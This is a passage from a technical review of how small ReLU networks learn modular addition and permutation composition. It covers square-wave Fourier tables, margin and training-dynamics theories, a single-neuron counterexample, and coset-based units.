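Swaroop trained a network with 256 ReLU units on 30 percent of the pairs, using a modulus of 97. The optimiser was AdamW with a weight decay of 1.0, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero. Swaroop repeated the training from 15 random starting points.

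In the trained networks, most units have strongly periodic input tables. The entries stay near one positive value for about half the period and near one negative value for the other half, with intermediate values only around the changes of sign. A cosine would rise and fall more gradually. In three runs Swaroop examined more closely, about 233 of the 256 units were periodic in this way, and the networks got 99.9 percent of answers right with these units alone.

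The phases of the periodic units follow Gromov's rule almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.999 between the output phase and the sum of the two input phases. So the trained ReLU network has the phases of the cosine solution but a different waveform.

### A unit that computes a logical AND

Suppose every entry in a unit's tables is exactly +1 or −1. If s is the entry for the first number and t is the entry for the second, the preactivation s + t is 2, 0 or −2.

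| First entry | Second entry | Preactivation | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The unit fires only when both numbers lie in their positive half-periods, which makes it a logical AND.

A small example shows how this helps with addition. If p = 11, the frequency is 1, and the first table is positive for 1 to 5 and the second for 2 to 6, the unit fires for 25 of the 121 pairs. The sums of those 25 pairs range from 3 to 11, and the most common is 7, which occurs five times. The output weights should therefore peak at 7. The tables are centred on 3 and 4, so this matches the phase rule that the output's centre is the sum of the inputs' centres. One unit indicates the sum only roughly, but hundreds of units with different centres and frequencies together determine it.

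The AND also answers the question of how a ReLU can multiply. For s and t equal to ±1,

ReLU(s + t) = (1/2)(1 + s + t + st),

and the last term is an exact product. With cosines as inputs, the ReLU supplies the product only approximately, mixed with higher harmonics. With two-level inputs it multiplies exactly, but what it multiplies are square waves.

The output weights then extract a cosine from that product. Averaged over the phases, the unit fires a quarter of the time with an output of 2. When it fires, A and B each lie within a quarter-turn of zero, a range over which the average of a cosine is 2/π. The average of cos(A + B − δ) over such pairs is therefore (2/π)² cos δ, and the unit's average contribution to the score of answer c is

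2 × (1/4) × (2/π)² cos δ = (2/π²) cos δ.

With cosine tables, the same average is (4/(3π²)) cos δ, which Swaroop derives with a double integral and which comes from the rectified cosine's second harmonic. For a given pair, a square-wave unit switches between two outputs while a cosine unit produces a graded value, but their average contributions differ only by a factor of 1.5. Using square-wave output weights also changes little. The average is then 1/4 − δ²/π² for δ up to a quarter-turn either way, and it never differs from (1/4) cos δ by more than about 0.014.

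For half of all pairs, the ideal AND unit's preactivation is exactly zero, which is the corner of the ReLU. In a trained unit, the bias and small irregularities in the tables determine whether it is on or off for those pairs, but its output is close to zero either way. A table of which units are on would record these differences even though they barely change the output, so it is better to describe the unit by whether its output is large or close to zero than by whether it is on or off.

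### Signal and noise

A finite network never gets the exact average, because its units' phases don't cancel perfectly. Swaroop therefore calculated how much a unit's contribution to the right answer varies, as well as its mean, for three combinations of ideal waves with random phases. The first three rows below come from those formulas, and the last two apply the same calculation to squaring units.

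| Activation | Input tables | Output weights | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | cosine | cosine | 0.135 | 0.481 | 0.281 |
| ReLU | square | cosine | 0.203 | 0.677 | 0.299 |
| ReLU | square | square | 0.250 | 0.968 | 0.258 |
| Squaring | cosine | cosine | 0.500 | 1.031 | 0.485 |
| Squaring | square | cosine | 0.811 | 1.828 | 0.443 |

When the outputs of N units are summed, the mean grows in proportion to N, while the noise grows only as the square root of N. Swaroop proves that all three ReLU combinations therefore reach perfect accuracy if the layer is wide enough. The proof for cosines supplies what was missing from Gromov's observation about ReLUs.

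The number of units needed for a given reliability is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio. With ReLUs, cosine input tables need about 14 percent more units than square ones, while with squaring, square tables need about 20 percent more than cosine ones. In networks that Swaroop built from these ideal waves, square input tables were likewise more accurate with ReLUs, and cosine tables with squaring. The ratios may also explain why Gromov's weights needed more width with ReLUs. On this estimate, a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases needs about three times as many units as a squaring network.

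### Replacing the trained weights

Swaroop also ran the ideal waves inside trained networks. For each unit, the test reads off the dominant frequency and the phases with a Fourier transform, then replaces the learned weights with ideal waves that have those frequencies and phases. All amplitudes become 1 and all biases 0. Some of the networks trained on partly false labels, with up to 30 percent of the training answers wrong. Swaroop tested each network at the end of training and also at an earlier point, when it had memorised its training examples but could not yet handle new pairs. (Researchers call the late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".)

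Both replacements in this table keep cosines as output weights, and the figures are average accuracies on held-out pairs.

| Wrong training labels | Stage | Original network | Cosine inputs | Square inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | end of training | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% |
| 30% | end of training | 0.40% | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| None | after memorising | 0.00% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| 30% | after memorising | 0.10% | 61.4% | 67.6% |

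In the second row, the original networks get almost everything wrong, but ideal waves with the same frequencies and phases get 95.8 percent right. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already in the weights rather than discovering a new one.

The weights do seem to contain the frequencies and phases needed for addition, but this is weaker evidence about what the network does with them. A copy that scores 95.8 percent where the original scores 0.40 percent is a bad model of the original's outputs. The replacement adds perfect waveforms and equal amplitudes, and it discards whatever else the weights contain. At the memorising stage, no ReLU unit passed Swaroop's threshold for a periodic table, and a unit's three tables shared a dominant frequency in only 16 percent of cases. When Swaroop restored the learned amplitudes and biases, accuracy with square inputs on clean data fell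 from 85 to 55 percent at that stage but hardly changed at the end of training.

The original networks in the last three rows also score below the 1 percent that blind guessing would give, probably because each answer occurs only once with any given first number and only once with any given second number. If the pair (a, b) is held out, no correctly labelled training example with a in first place or b in second place has the same answer as (a, b). A network that has learned which answers go with which numbers in each position will therefore tend to avoid the right one. The addition algorithm may be present in these networks but outweighed by these learned associations.

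The replacements provide almost no evidence about the waveform. On clean networks, the cosine and square versions differ by 0.04 percentage points. Square replacements also scored at least 99.5 percent in trained networks with three other activation functions, whose tables are not square. Square inputs do better than cosines in the noisy networks, but the calculation with random phases predicts that advantage for any ReLU network, whatever the shape of its learned tables. Comparing each unit's real activations with the two ideal versions would be a more direct test. For pairs where both entries are positive, square tables predict a constant output, while cosine tables predict one that varies between zero and the maximum.

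### How square are the waves?

The direct evidence that ReLU networks' tables differ from those of other networks is Swaroop's bimodality score, which measures how strongly a table's entries cluster around two values. The ReLU networks average 0.68, while networks with other activation functions range from 0.27 to 0.43. The score stays about the same for moduli from 61 to 149. It rises with the number of units, from about 0.48 with 16 units to about 0.65 with 96, and then levels off.

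The size of a wave's harmonics shows how far it is from a cosine. A cosine has none above its fundamental, while a square wave has a third harmonic one-third as large as its fundamental and a fifth harmonic one-fifth as large.

| Table | Third harmonic | Fifth harmonic |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0 |
| Trained ReLU networks, at most | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Square wave | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The third harmonic has much of the strength it would have in a square wave, but the fifth is barely larger than the other harmonics, which average 0.04 to 0.06. Swaroop attributes the shortfall to noise and to the intermediate values where the weights change sign.

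The published harmonics describe a waveform between a cosine and a square wave, but they don't settle which of the two the tables are closer to. If a table had only these two harmonics, aligned as in a square wave, a cosine scaled for the best fit would explain about 95 percent of its variance, and a square wave scaled the same way would explain about 91 percent. The difference is small enough that small higher harmonics, or differences between units that are lost in the averages, could reverse it.

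Swaroop tests the claim statistically in an appendix. For each unit, the test measures the mean squared difference between the learned table and an ideal square wave, and between the table and a cosine. The test has two problems. First, the cosine's amplitude is 4/π times the square wave's, which makes it the best cosine approximation to that square wave, not to the weights. Second, the significance test compares periodic units with non-periodic ones. In all 15 runs, the square wave's advantage over the cosine was significantly larger for periodic units than for non-periodic ones, but that could be true even if most periodic units were closer to a cosine. Swaroop plots the individual differences for four runs but doesn't give the average error of either fit.

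### Why a ReLU favours flat tops

There is a fairly simple reason for a ReLU network to flatten its waves. Suppose the first number is at the peak of a cosine table. The preactivation is then 1 + cos B, which is never negative, so the unit is on whatever the second number is. Raising the peak entry would therefore add the same amount to the unit's output for all second numbers, and that constant averages out of the score. Extra weight at the peak thus increases the weight decay penalty without changing the score.

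For a first number 45 degrees away from the peak, the unit is off for a quarter of the second numbers. When it is on, the sum of the two numbers tends to agree with its output weights. Raising this entry does improve the average score. A network under weight decay therefore gains by lowering the peaks of its waves and raising their shoulders.

Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so we compare tables with the same root-mean-square size. With ReLUs, random phases and cosine output weights, a square wave gives the right answer an average score 6 percent higher than a cosine does. A wave with flat tops joined by straight ramps, with about a quarter of its entries on the ramps, beats the cosine by 10 percent. Its third and fifth harmonics are 0.27 and 0.09 of the fundamental, which are closer to Swaroop's 0.22 and 0.07 than a square wave's are.

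With squaring units, the cosine beats the square wave by 23 percent, as expected from the theorem Liu and Lu restate. Only the table's fundamental contributes to the average with these units, so any weight put on harmonics is wasted.

This calculation ignores the noise from imperfect cancellation, and it doesn't model training, so it can't show that networks reach the best waveform. But it suggests that the ramps are part of a good solution rather than just defects in a square wave. It also can't account for all ReLU networks, because *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports ReLU tables that cosines fit almost perfectly.

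### Other activation functions

Swaroop trained the same network with four other activation functions, three times each. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions that resemble the ReLU but have a rounded corner. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

| Activation | Bimodality | Correlation with the phase rule | Accuracy | Accuracy with square inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.68 | 0.999 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
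| GELU | 0.38 | 1.000 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| SiLU | 0.40 | 0.999 | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Squaring | 0.27 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Tanh | 0.43 | 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.8% |

The bimodality and correlation in the squaring row exclude units whose weights had all shrunk to nearly zero. Every activation function except tanh leads to the same phase rule, but only the ReLU leads to nearly two-level tables. GELU doesn't, even though it closely approximates the ReLU when its inputs are large. The calculation for ReLUs doesn't depend on the size of the weights, whereas a GELU looks more like a smooth curve when the preactivations are small. That may be why rounding the corner is enough to lose the flat tops, but Swaroop's measurements don't test this explanation.

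Tanh networks learn the task about as well as the others, but the replacement reduces their performance to chance. Their output phase is either the sum of the input phases, as the rule predicts, or that sum plus 180 degrees. When Swaroop treats those two cases as equivalent, the correlation rises from 0.05 to 0.97. Swaroop leaves the explanation to future work.

The biases are a good candidate. Tanh changes sign when its input does, so it lacks the even part that the mechanism needs. With ideal cosine or square tables and no bias, a tanh unit contributes nothing to the cos δ term on average. A bias creates an even part by moving the unit to a bent part of the curve. This even part has the opposite sign to the bias, because tanh curves downwards for positive inputs and upwards for negative ones. Only units with positive biases would then need output weights shifted by half a turn. Swaroop's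 replacement sets every bias to zero, which would destroy the mechanism.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* offers some support for this. In its network, which had no biases, tanh generalised very poorly, while ReLU and squaring generalised well. The paper attributes tanh's failure to its lack of a second-order term around zero, which amounts to the same point about the even part. But the two experiments differ in other ways, including the amount of training data. Sorting Swaroop's tanh units by the sign of their biases would be a quick way to check.

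### The number of units

In Swaroop's runs, about 47 percent of the 256 units in the squaring networks ended up with input weights of practically zero, and removing them changed nothing. None of the ReLU units ended up this way. The ReLU networks needed 192 units to get more than 99 percent of answers right in all three runs, and 128 weren't enough.

In *Symmetry without a manifold*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) compared the two activations directly. They trained networks of different widths on half of all pairs and recorded the width at which accuracy on the other half first reached 90 percent. The ranges cover different strengths of weight decay.

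| | p = 47 | p = 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring units needed | 26–31 | 24–27 |
| ReLU units needed | 79–88 | 23–58 |
| Training pairs | 1,104 | 6,384 |

At p = 47 the ReLU networks need about three times as many units, which happens to match the estimate from random phases. At p = 113 the ranges overlap, although that estimate doesn't depend on p. Trained networks don't have random phases, so we can't expect the estimate to predict their width.

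Kam and colleagues suspected that the ReLU networks at p = 47 had too little training data. They raised the training share from a half to four-fifths and measured the widths again on a common set of held-out pairs. At a weight decay of 1, ReLU networks had needed 1.53 times as many units at p = 47 as at p = 113, and with the extra data this ratio fell to 0.95. For squaring networks the ratio rose from 1.14 to 1.30, so the extra data removed a difference specific to the ReLU networks.

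Kam and colleagues also construct an explicit solution for squaring units that cancels every unwanted term exactly. It uses eight units per frequency, or 184 for all the frequencies at p = 47. The trained ReLU networks at this modulus reached 90 percent accuracy with fewer than a hundred units. They don't need exact cancellation, because the correct answer only has to have a higher output than the others.

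## Whether training forces ReLU neurons onto one frequency

Most of Swaroop's tables repeat at one basic frequency, although they aren't cosines. Several theories explain why training should give each unit a single frequency. But their main proofs replace the ReLU with a squaring activation or a smooth function, and a counterexample from August 2026 shows that a ReLU unit can finish training with every frequency equally strong.

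### The margin argument

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which weights of a fixed total size solve modular addition with the largest margin. The margin on a pair of inputs is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong one, and a network's overall margin is its smallest margin on any pair. The total size is fixed because larger weights give a larger margin. An earlier theorem shows that as the training penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimise the loss approach the largest possible margin for their size. The theorem applies only to these loss-minimising weights, which gradient descent may not find.

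For a squaring unit, (u(a) + v(b))² contains the product 2·u(a)·v(b), and only this product helps to identify the sum. Averaged over all pairs, the unit's contribution to the right answer's advantage is proportional to

Σₖ û(k) · v̂(k) · ŵ(−k),

where û(k), v̂(k) and ŵ(k) are the Fourier coefficients of its two input tables and its output weights. Each term multiplies three coefficients of the same frequency. If a unit spreads a fixed amount of weight equally over n frequencies, each coefficient shrinks by a factor of √n, so each product shrinks by n√n. There are n products, so the total falls by √n. A unit with two frequencies therefore achieves 71 percent of what a unit with one frequency can.

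The rest of the proof combines single-frequency units so that every pair has the same margin and all its wrong answers get the same score. The smallest margin then equals the average margin, which no other network can exceed. This construction needs 4(p − 1) units. At that width or above, every network with the largest margin uses every frequency and has single-cosine tables that obey Gromov's phase rule. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of k numbers, for which the required width is 2²ᵏ⁻¹(p − 1)/2, or 2,944 units for four numbers and p = 47.

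The theorem measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the units' sizes (the L₂,₃ norm). Doubling all of a squaring unit's weights multiplies both its output and this penalty by eight, so the penalty favours neither a few large units nor many small ones. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares, so its penalty only quadruples, which favours a few large units. That may be why nearly half the units in Swaroop's squaring networks shrank to almost nothing. Doubling a ReLU unit's weights multiplies both its output and the weight decay penalty by four, so weight decay favours neither arrangement, and none of Swaroop's ReLU units shrank this way.

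A network can solve modular addition without sparse frequencies. Morwani and colleagues also construct a squaring network that memorises the whole addition table, using two units for each pair of inputs. Each of its weight tables has a single non-zero entry, so all frequencies are equally strong. The network gets every answer right, but its margin is smaller than the cosine solution's.

The proof doesn't apply to ReLUs, because a ReLU doesn't produce a clean product. ReLUs do better with flat-topped waves than with cosines of the same size, so a margin argument for ReLUs might predict one basic frequency plus some of its harmonics.

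The experiments by Morwani and colleagues fit that expectation. They trained networks of 500 units with p = 71 and measured how much of each table's power lay at its strongest frequency. In the squaring network, the share was almost exactly 1 for every unit, as the theorem predicts. In the ReLU network, it clustered around 0.9. A square wave would have a share of 0.81, and the flat-topped wave with ramps about 0.92. But we can't tell from the share alone whether the remaining tenth lies in harmonics or is scattered over unrelated frequencies.

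### Competition within a unit

A margin theorem describes where training should end, but not how it gets there. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* follows the weights from a random start, when every table contains every frequency. For one frequency in one unit, let α be its amplitude in the input table, β its amplitude in the output weights, and D the mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. While the weights are small, squaring units obey approximately

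dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D and dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D.

These equations involve no other frequency or unit. The mismatch D shrinks over time, which speeds up growth, and growth speeds up alignment. The largest amplitudes also grow fastest relative to their size. Suppose two frequencies in a unit are both perfectly aligned, with α = √2·β, and one starts 10 percent stronger. By the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, the weaker one has grown only tenfold.

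The paper calls this a lottery, since the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. It proves that if all the frequencies in a unit start with equal amplitudes, then with high probability the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate. The proof covers squaring units early in training, while the network's answers are still close to a uniform guess. At that stage, lowering the loss is the same as raising the average margin, so the two theories describe the same pressure towards a single frequency.

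Two other accounts also don't cover ReLUs. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that a squaring network learns frequencies one after another. In its example with p = 20, each input number is represented by a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves with different strengths, and the network learns the strongest wave first.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the Fourier waves from statistics of the training data instead of assuming them. On the full addition table, these statistics form matrices that shift a list by a fixed number of places, and the Fourier waves are the patterns that all such shifts preserve up to a constant factor. In this account, a unit survives weight decay only if one of its frequencies grows fast enough to overcome the decay. The derivation assumes an activation function that is smooth near zero. ReLU has a corner there, and making the weights smaller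 doesn't smooth it out, because the corner looks the same at every scale.

### Cosines in one ReLU network, flat tops in another

The main proofs in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* are for squaring units, but most of its experiments use ReLUs. Squaring networks often trained unstably, because a few well-aligned units grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. In the main ReLU network, each of the 512 units settled on a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies available at p = 23. Fitted cosines match the plotted tables almost perfectly. This seems to conflict with Swaroop's nearly two-level tables, though the two experiments differ in many ways.

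| | *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | Swaroop |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 23 | 97 |
| ReLU units | 512 | 256 |
| Units per available frequency | about 47 | about 5 |
| Training pairs | all 529 | 30% of 9,409 |
| Weight decay | none | 1.0 |
| Input tables | one, shared by both numbers | two |
| Biases | none | yes |
| Evidence for the waveform | plots of Fourier coefficients and fitted cosines | bimodality score and harmonics |

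Weight decay doesn't seem to explain the difference. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also describes runs with a weight decay of 2.0, trained on three-quarters of the pairs, and in those runs the decay made the single-frequency pattern cleaner. Width doesn't explain the difference either, since Swaroop's tables became more square as the number of units rose. Sharing one table between the two numbers is a better candidate, because the network of Yip and colleagues also did this and its tables were close to cosines too.

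The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. When the experimenters started ReLU units with exactly one frequency, small waves appeared during training at three and five times that frequency in the input table, and at two and three times in the output weights. The paper proves, for large p, that a ReLU unit made of exact cosines receives a push towards these harmonics, which weakens roughly as the square of the multiple. (Its proposition says that only the output weights are restricted to odd multiples, but the derivation and the experiment both give that restriction to the input table.)

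The derivation also gives the shape of the push. For a table entry at an angle θ from the peak of the wave, it is proportional to

|sin θ| · cos θ.

This is zero at the peak and largest 45 degrees away, so training raises the shoulders of the wave but not its peak. It pushes the third harmonic three-fifths as strongly as the basic frequency, in the direction that flattens the top. A ReLU unit that starts as an exact cosine therefore doesn't stay one, even in the setting where the fitted cosines look almost perfect.

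The harmonics in Swaroop's tables would be easy to miss in a plot of Fourier coefficients, because a third harmonic with 0.22 times the amplitude of the basic wave has only 5 percent of its power. Computing Swaroop's bimodality score for the 512-unit network would show how far the two results disagree.

### A unit that never settles on a frequency

All these theories leave open what a single ReLU unit must do. In an open problem written under the direction of Lionel Levine, the AI model Claude Fable 5 considered one ReLU unit trained on the full addition table without weight decay, starting from random weights that make it active for at least one pair. It asked whether the unit's weights, rescaled to a fixed total size, almost surely converge to a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that they need not.

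The unit has input tables u and v and output weights w, and no bias. In Memana's example they start as follows, with ε, A and B positive:

| | Entry for 0 | Every other entry |
|---|---|---|
| u and v | ε/2 | −B |
| w | −A | 0 |

B is larger than ε/2, so the unit is active for only one of the p² pairs, (0, 0). The right answer there is 0, but the unit's output weight for 0 is negative, so the unit lowers the right answer's score. Gradient descent can reduce this error by correcting the output weights or by turning the unit off.

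Let s be the preactivation on (0, 0), which starts at ε. Let g be the output weight for a wrong answer minus the output weight for 0, which starts at A. If π is the probability the network gives to the right answer, then

ds/dt = −(2/p²)(1 − π) g,

dg/dt = −(1/(p(p − 1)))(1 − π) s.

Both quantities fall, and the outcome depends on which reaches zero first. Dividing one equation by the other removes π and shows that

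g² − (p/(2(p − 1))) s²

stays constant throughout. If A is large enough compared with ε, this constant is positive. Then g can't reach zero while s is still positive, since that would make the expression zero or negative. So the unit turns off while its output weights are still wrong.

It does so in finite time because, as long as g and s are positive, the network gives the right answer a probability of at most 1/p, which keeps s falling at no less than a fixed positive rate. With p = 97, ε = 0.1 and A = 1, the unit dies by about time 477 (learning rate multiplied by steps, for small steps), when g has fallen only from 1 to about 0.997. After that no pair activates the unit, so its gradient is zero and its weights stop changing.

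At that point u and v hold 0 in one position and −B everywhere else. Without its average, each table is a single spike, and so are the output weights. A spike contains all frequencies equally. Counting the sine and cosine at one frequency as a single class, there are (p − 1)/2 classes, and each holds a share of

2/(p − 1)

of the total power. That is one half for p = 5 and about 2 percent for p = 97, where a single-frequency unit would have 100 percent in one class. (For p = 3 there is only one class, so the prediction holds trivially.)

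The tables were also spikes at the start, so training didn't create this flat spectrum. It stopped before one frequency could dominate. Memana's example still refutes the claim that training almost surely converges to one frequency. Small changes to the starting weights lead to nearly the same result, so the example covers a region of starting weights, and a random Gaussian start falls in that region with positive probability.

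That probability is tiny for large p. For p = 97, the pairs (0, 1), (1, 2), …, (96, 0) use each table entry exactly once, so with Gaussian weights each pair is inactive with probability one half, independently of the others. For (0, 0) to be the only active pair, all 97 must be inactive. Even counting every possible position of the active pair, the chance of such a start is below 1 in 10²⁵. Other starting weights may also fail to settle on one frequency, but Memana's theorems don't estimate how often that happens.

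### Removing the corner

An appendix, which the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana revised, strengthens the result. The first example relied on setting the ReLU's slope to zero at its corner, where the slope is ambiguous. In a second region of starting weights, the unit dies whichever slope one chooses. It can also die under ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size, where a single step can turn it off for every pair.

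In another example, the unit again starts active only on (0, 0), but its output weights favour the right answer, so it stays active forever. Training raises its preactivation on (0, 0) without limit, and the unit memorises that one sum. Raising u(0) and v(0) also raises the preactivations of other pairs that contain a 0, such as (0, 5). But if the unit began to fire on (0, 5), it would favour the wrong answer 0, and the gradient would push the preactivation back down. The preactivations of these pairs therefore end up at exactly zero, the ReLU's corner. Every frequency class again ends with a share of 2/(p − 1), and the network still assigns equal probability to every answer on all pairs except (0, 0).

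The unit can die even when the activation function has no corner. Memana replaces the ReLU with an infinitely smooth function that is exactly zero for negative inputs and equals the ReLU above some small positive value. The unit's preactivation then approaches zero gradually instead of reaching it at a definite time, but the weights still converge to a limit with a flat spectrum.

So smoothing the corner isn't enough to make the prediction hold. Both ways of failing rely on a range of inputs where the activation function is exactly flat, which makes the flat half of the ReLU the more likely cause. But Memana's theorems don't prove that the flat half is necessary for the failure. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), would test this because it resembles a ReLU but is positive and sloping everywhere. A softplus unit's weights therefore keep receiving some gradient from every pair, and whether the unit must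 settle on one frequency is still open. The theorems also don't cover momentum, the Adam optimiser or training on random batches.

### From one unit to a wide network

Memana's result is consistent with the margin theorem, which assumes squaring units and a width of at least 4(p − 1), or 384 units for p = 97. A single unit couldn't solve modular addition whatever its frequencies were. The counterexample does rule out one explanation of the Fourier pattern, that gradient descent on an addition table drives every active ReLU unit to a single frequency wherever it starts. A correct theorem for ReLUs would have to restrict the starting weights, allow exceptions or rely on the presence of other units.

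A unit could die this way inside a wide network too, because early in training, when the network's outputs are small, each unit receives nearly the same gradient as it would alone. But a dead unit adds nothing to any score, so a Fourier description of the remaining units could still account for the whole computation. Weight decay would shrink every entry in the dead unit's tables by the same factor, so their spectrum would stay flat as their size fell towards zero. A count of single-frequency units should therefore weight each unit by its effect on the output.

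Wide ReLU networks can lose many units and still implement the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units on addition with p = 31. About 84 units in the first layer ended up nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average. These units faded because their gradients were too small to counteract weight decay, whereas Memana's faded for a different reason. Nearly all units were in use when the network first fitted its training pairs, and the layer came to rely on fewer of them while the network was learning to generalise.

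Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients so that every first-layer unit received a gradient of the same size. The effective number of units rose from about 154 to 254, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. Both versions of the network used the same Fourier algorithm, and the fitted trigonometric formula on its own classified every held-out pair correctly.

A unit that memorises one sum is a more serious exception, because it does affect the output. In a wide network, other units might learn that sum as part of the general pattern, which would remove most of the gradient that keeps the memorising unit growing. Memana's one-unit model can't test this. The closest evidence comes from the 512-unit ReLU network with p = 23, which was also trained on the full table without weight decay. It started from ordinary random weights, and none of its units ended with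 a flat spectrum.

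## Permutation networks explained first by Fourier analysis and then by cosets

Unlike in modular addition, order usually matters when combining permutations, which are rearrangements of objects. In 2023, two teams studied the same kind of ReLU network trained to combine permutations and reached different conclusions. One concluded that the network multiplies matrices, the counterpart of the Fourier account of modular addition. The other found units that follow an on-off rule. A third team later showed that both had described parts of one structure.

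### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

The notation 231 means the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The product ab means applying b first, then a. If a is 132 and b is 213, then ab is 312 but ba is 231.

The six permutations of three objects form the group S₃, because the product of any two is one of the six and each has an inverse among the six. Most of the experiments use S₅, which has 120 permutations. A network trained on S₅ receives two permutations, a and b, as one-hot vectors and has to identify their product ab from the 120 possible answers.

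A subgroup is a smaller set that is itself a group, such as 123 and 213, the two permutations that leave 3 in place. Applying a fixed permutation after each member of a subgroup gives a coset. The cosets of the subgroup 123 and 213 sort the six permutations by where they send 3. Applying the fixed permutation before each member gives a different kind of coset. For the subgroup that leaves 1 in place, these cosets sort the permutations by which object they send to 1.

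| Permutation | Where it sends 3 | Which object it sends to 1 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| 213 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 132 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 312 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| 321 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 231 | 1 | 3 | +1 |

(The sign is +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.)

Together, the two sortings determine whether the permutation ab sends 3 to 1. It does exactly when b sends 3 to the object that a sends to 1.

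### Matrices in place of waves

We can represent each number on a clock face by the matrix that rotates the plane through its angle. The entries are cosines and sines, and multiplying two of these matrices adds the numbers. A representation of a group generalizes this by assigning a matrix ρ(g) to every member g so that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). Irreducible representations, or irreps, which no change of coordinates can split into smaller blocks, take the place of frequencies.

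S₃ has three irreps. One assigns the number 1 to everything, and another assigns the sign. The third consists of the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle with corners labelled 1, 2 and 3. Together they have 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 entries, and any table of six numbers is a weighted sum of those entries. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, give the general formula:

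f(g) = Σ d · tr(F·ρ(g)), summed over the irreps ρ.

Here d is the size of the irrep's matrices, F is a matrix of coefficients for that irrep, and tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). As on the clock face, the description is informative only when a few irreps are enough.

S₅ has seven irreps, with sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The most important one here, the standard irrep, comes from the permutation matrices. These are 5 × 5 grids with a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation sends j to i, and 0 otherwise. Removing the one direction that every permutation leaves unchanged reduces them to size 4.

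### The matrix account

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them to get ρ(ab), and give each answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹). The score is highest when c = ab, because ρ(ab) and ρ(c)⁻¹ then cancel. For modular addition, the score equals 2 cos ω(a + b − c), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

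The main network had 128 ReLU units and trained on 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs of permutations in S₅. The standard irrep accounted for 93 percent of the variance in its input tables, and the sign accounted for 7 percent. Of the units, 119 used the standard irrep, seven used the sign, and two were always off. The two trace formulas explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the 120 scores, and replacing the scores with that approximation cut the loss by 70 percent.

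The ReLUs have to do the multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues worked this out for the sign, where four units are enough. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

They expected larger matrices to work similarly but didn't trace how. They gave a formula for multiplying entries equal to −1, 0 or 1, but it requires a bias in each unit, and their main network had no biases in that layer. In the units that used the standard irrep, only 11 percent of the output variance matched ρ(ab), while about 77 percent matched ρ(a) or ρ(b) separately and 12 percent matched none of the three. The product still mattered, since deleting its standard part raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from uniform guessing.

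The formula's fit to the scores also varied, explaining 39 to 85 percent of the variance in four S₅ networks, compared with 93 to 98 percent for addition modulo 113. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the shortfall to ReLUs only approximating multiplication.

### One unit on three objects

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on S₅ and 100 on S₆. When they plotted what each input contributed to a unit's preactivation, they saw only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. More than 99 percent of the units showed some concentration on cosets, and most of those had almost no variation within a coset. Deleting the units that showed no concentration on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

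For example, suppose a unit for S₃ has a first table that holds 1, 0 or −1 when a sends object 1, 2 or 3 to 1, respectively. Its second table holds −1, 0 or 1 when b sends 3 to 1, 2 or 3, respectively. The unit then has the following preactivations, with four of the 36 input pairs in each cell.

| | b sends 3 to 1 | b sends 3 to 2 | b sends 3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sends 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
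| a sends 2 to 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| a sends 3 to 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The zeros on the diagonal are exactly the pairs for which ab sends 3 to 1. After the ReLU, the unit fires only in the three cells above the diagonal, so when it fires, ab doesn't send 3 to 1. When it is silent, ab may or may not send 3 to 1, because the ReLU has also set the negative values below the diagonal to zero. A second unit with both tables negated fires in those three cells, so both units are silent only when ab sends 3 to 1.

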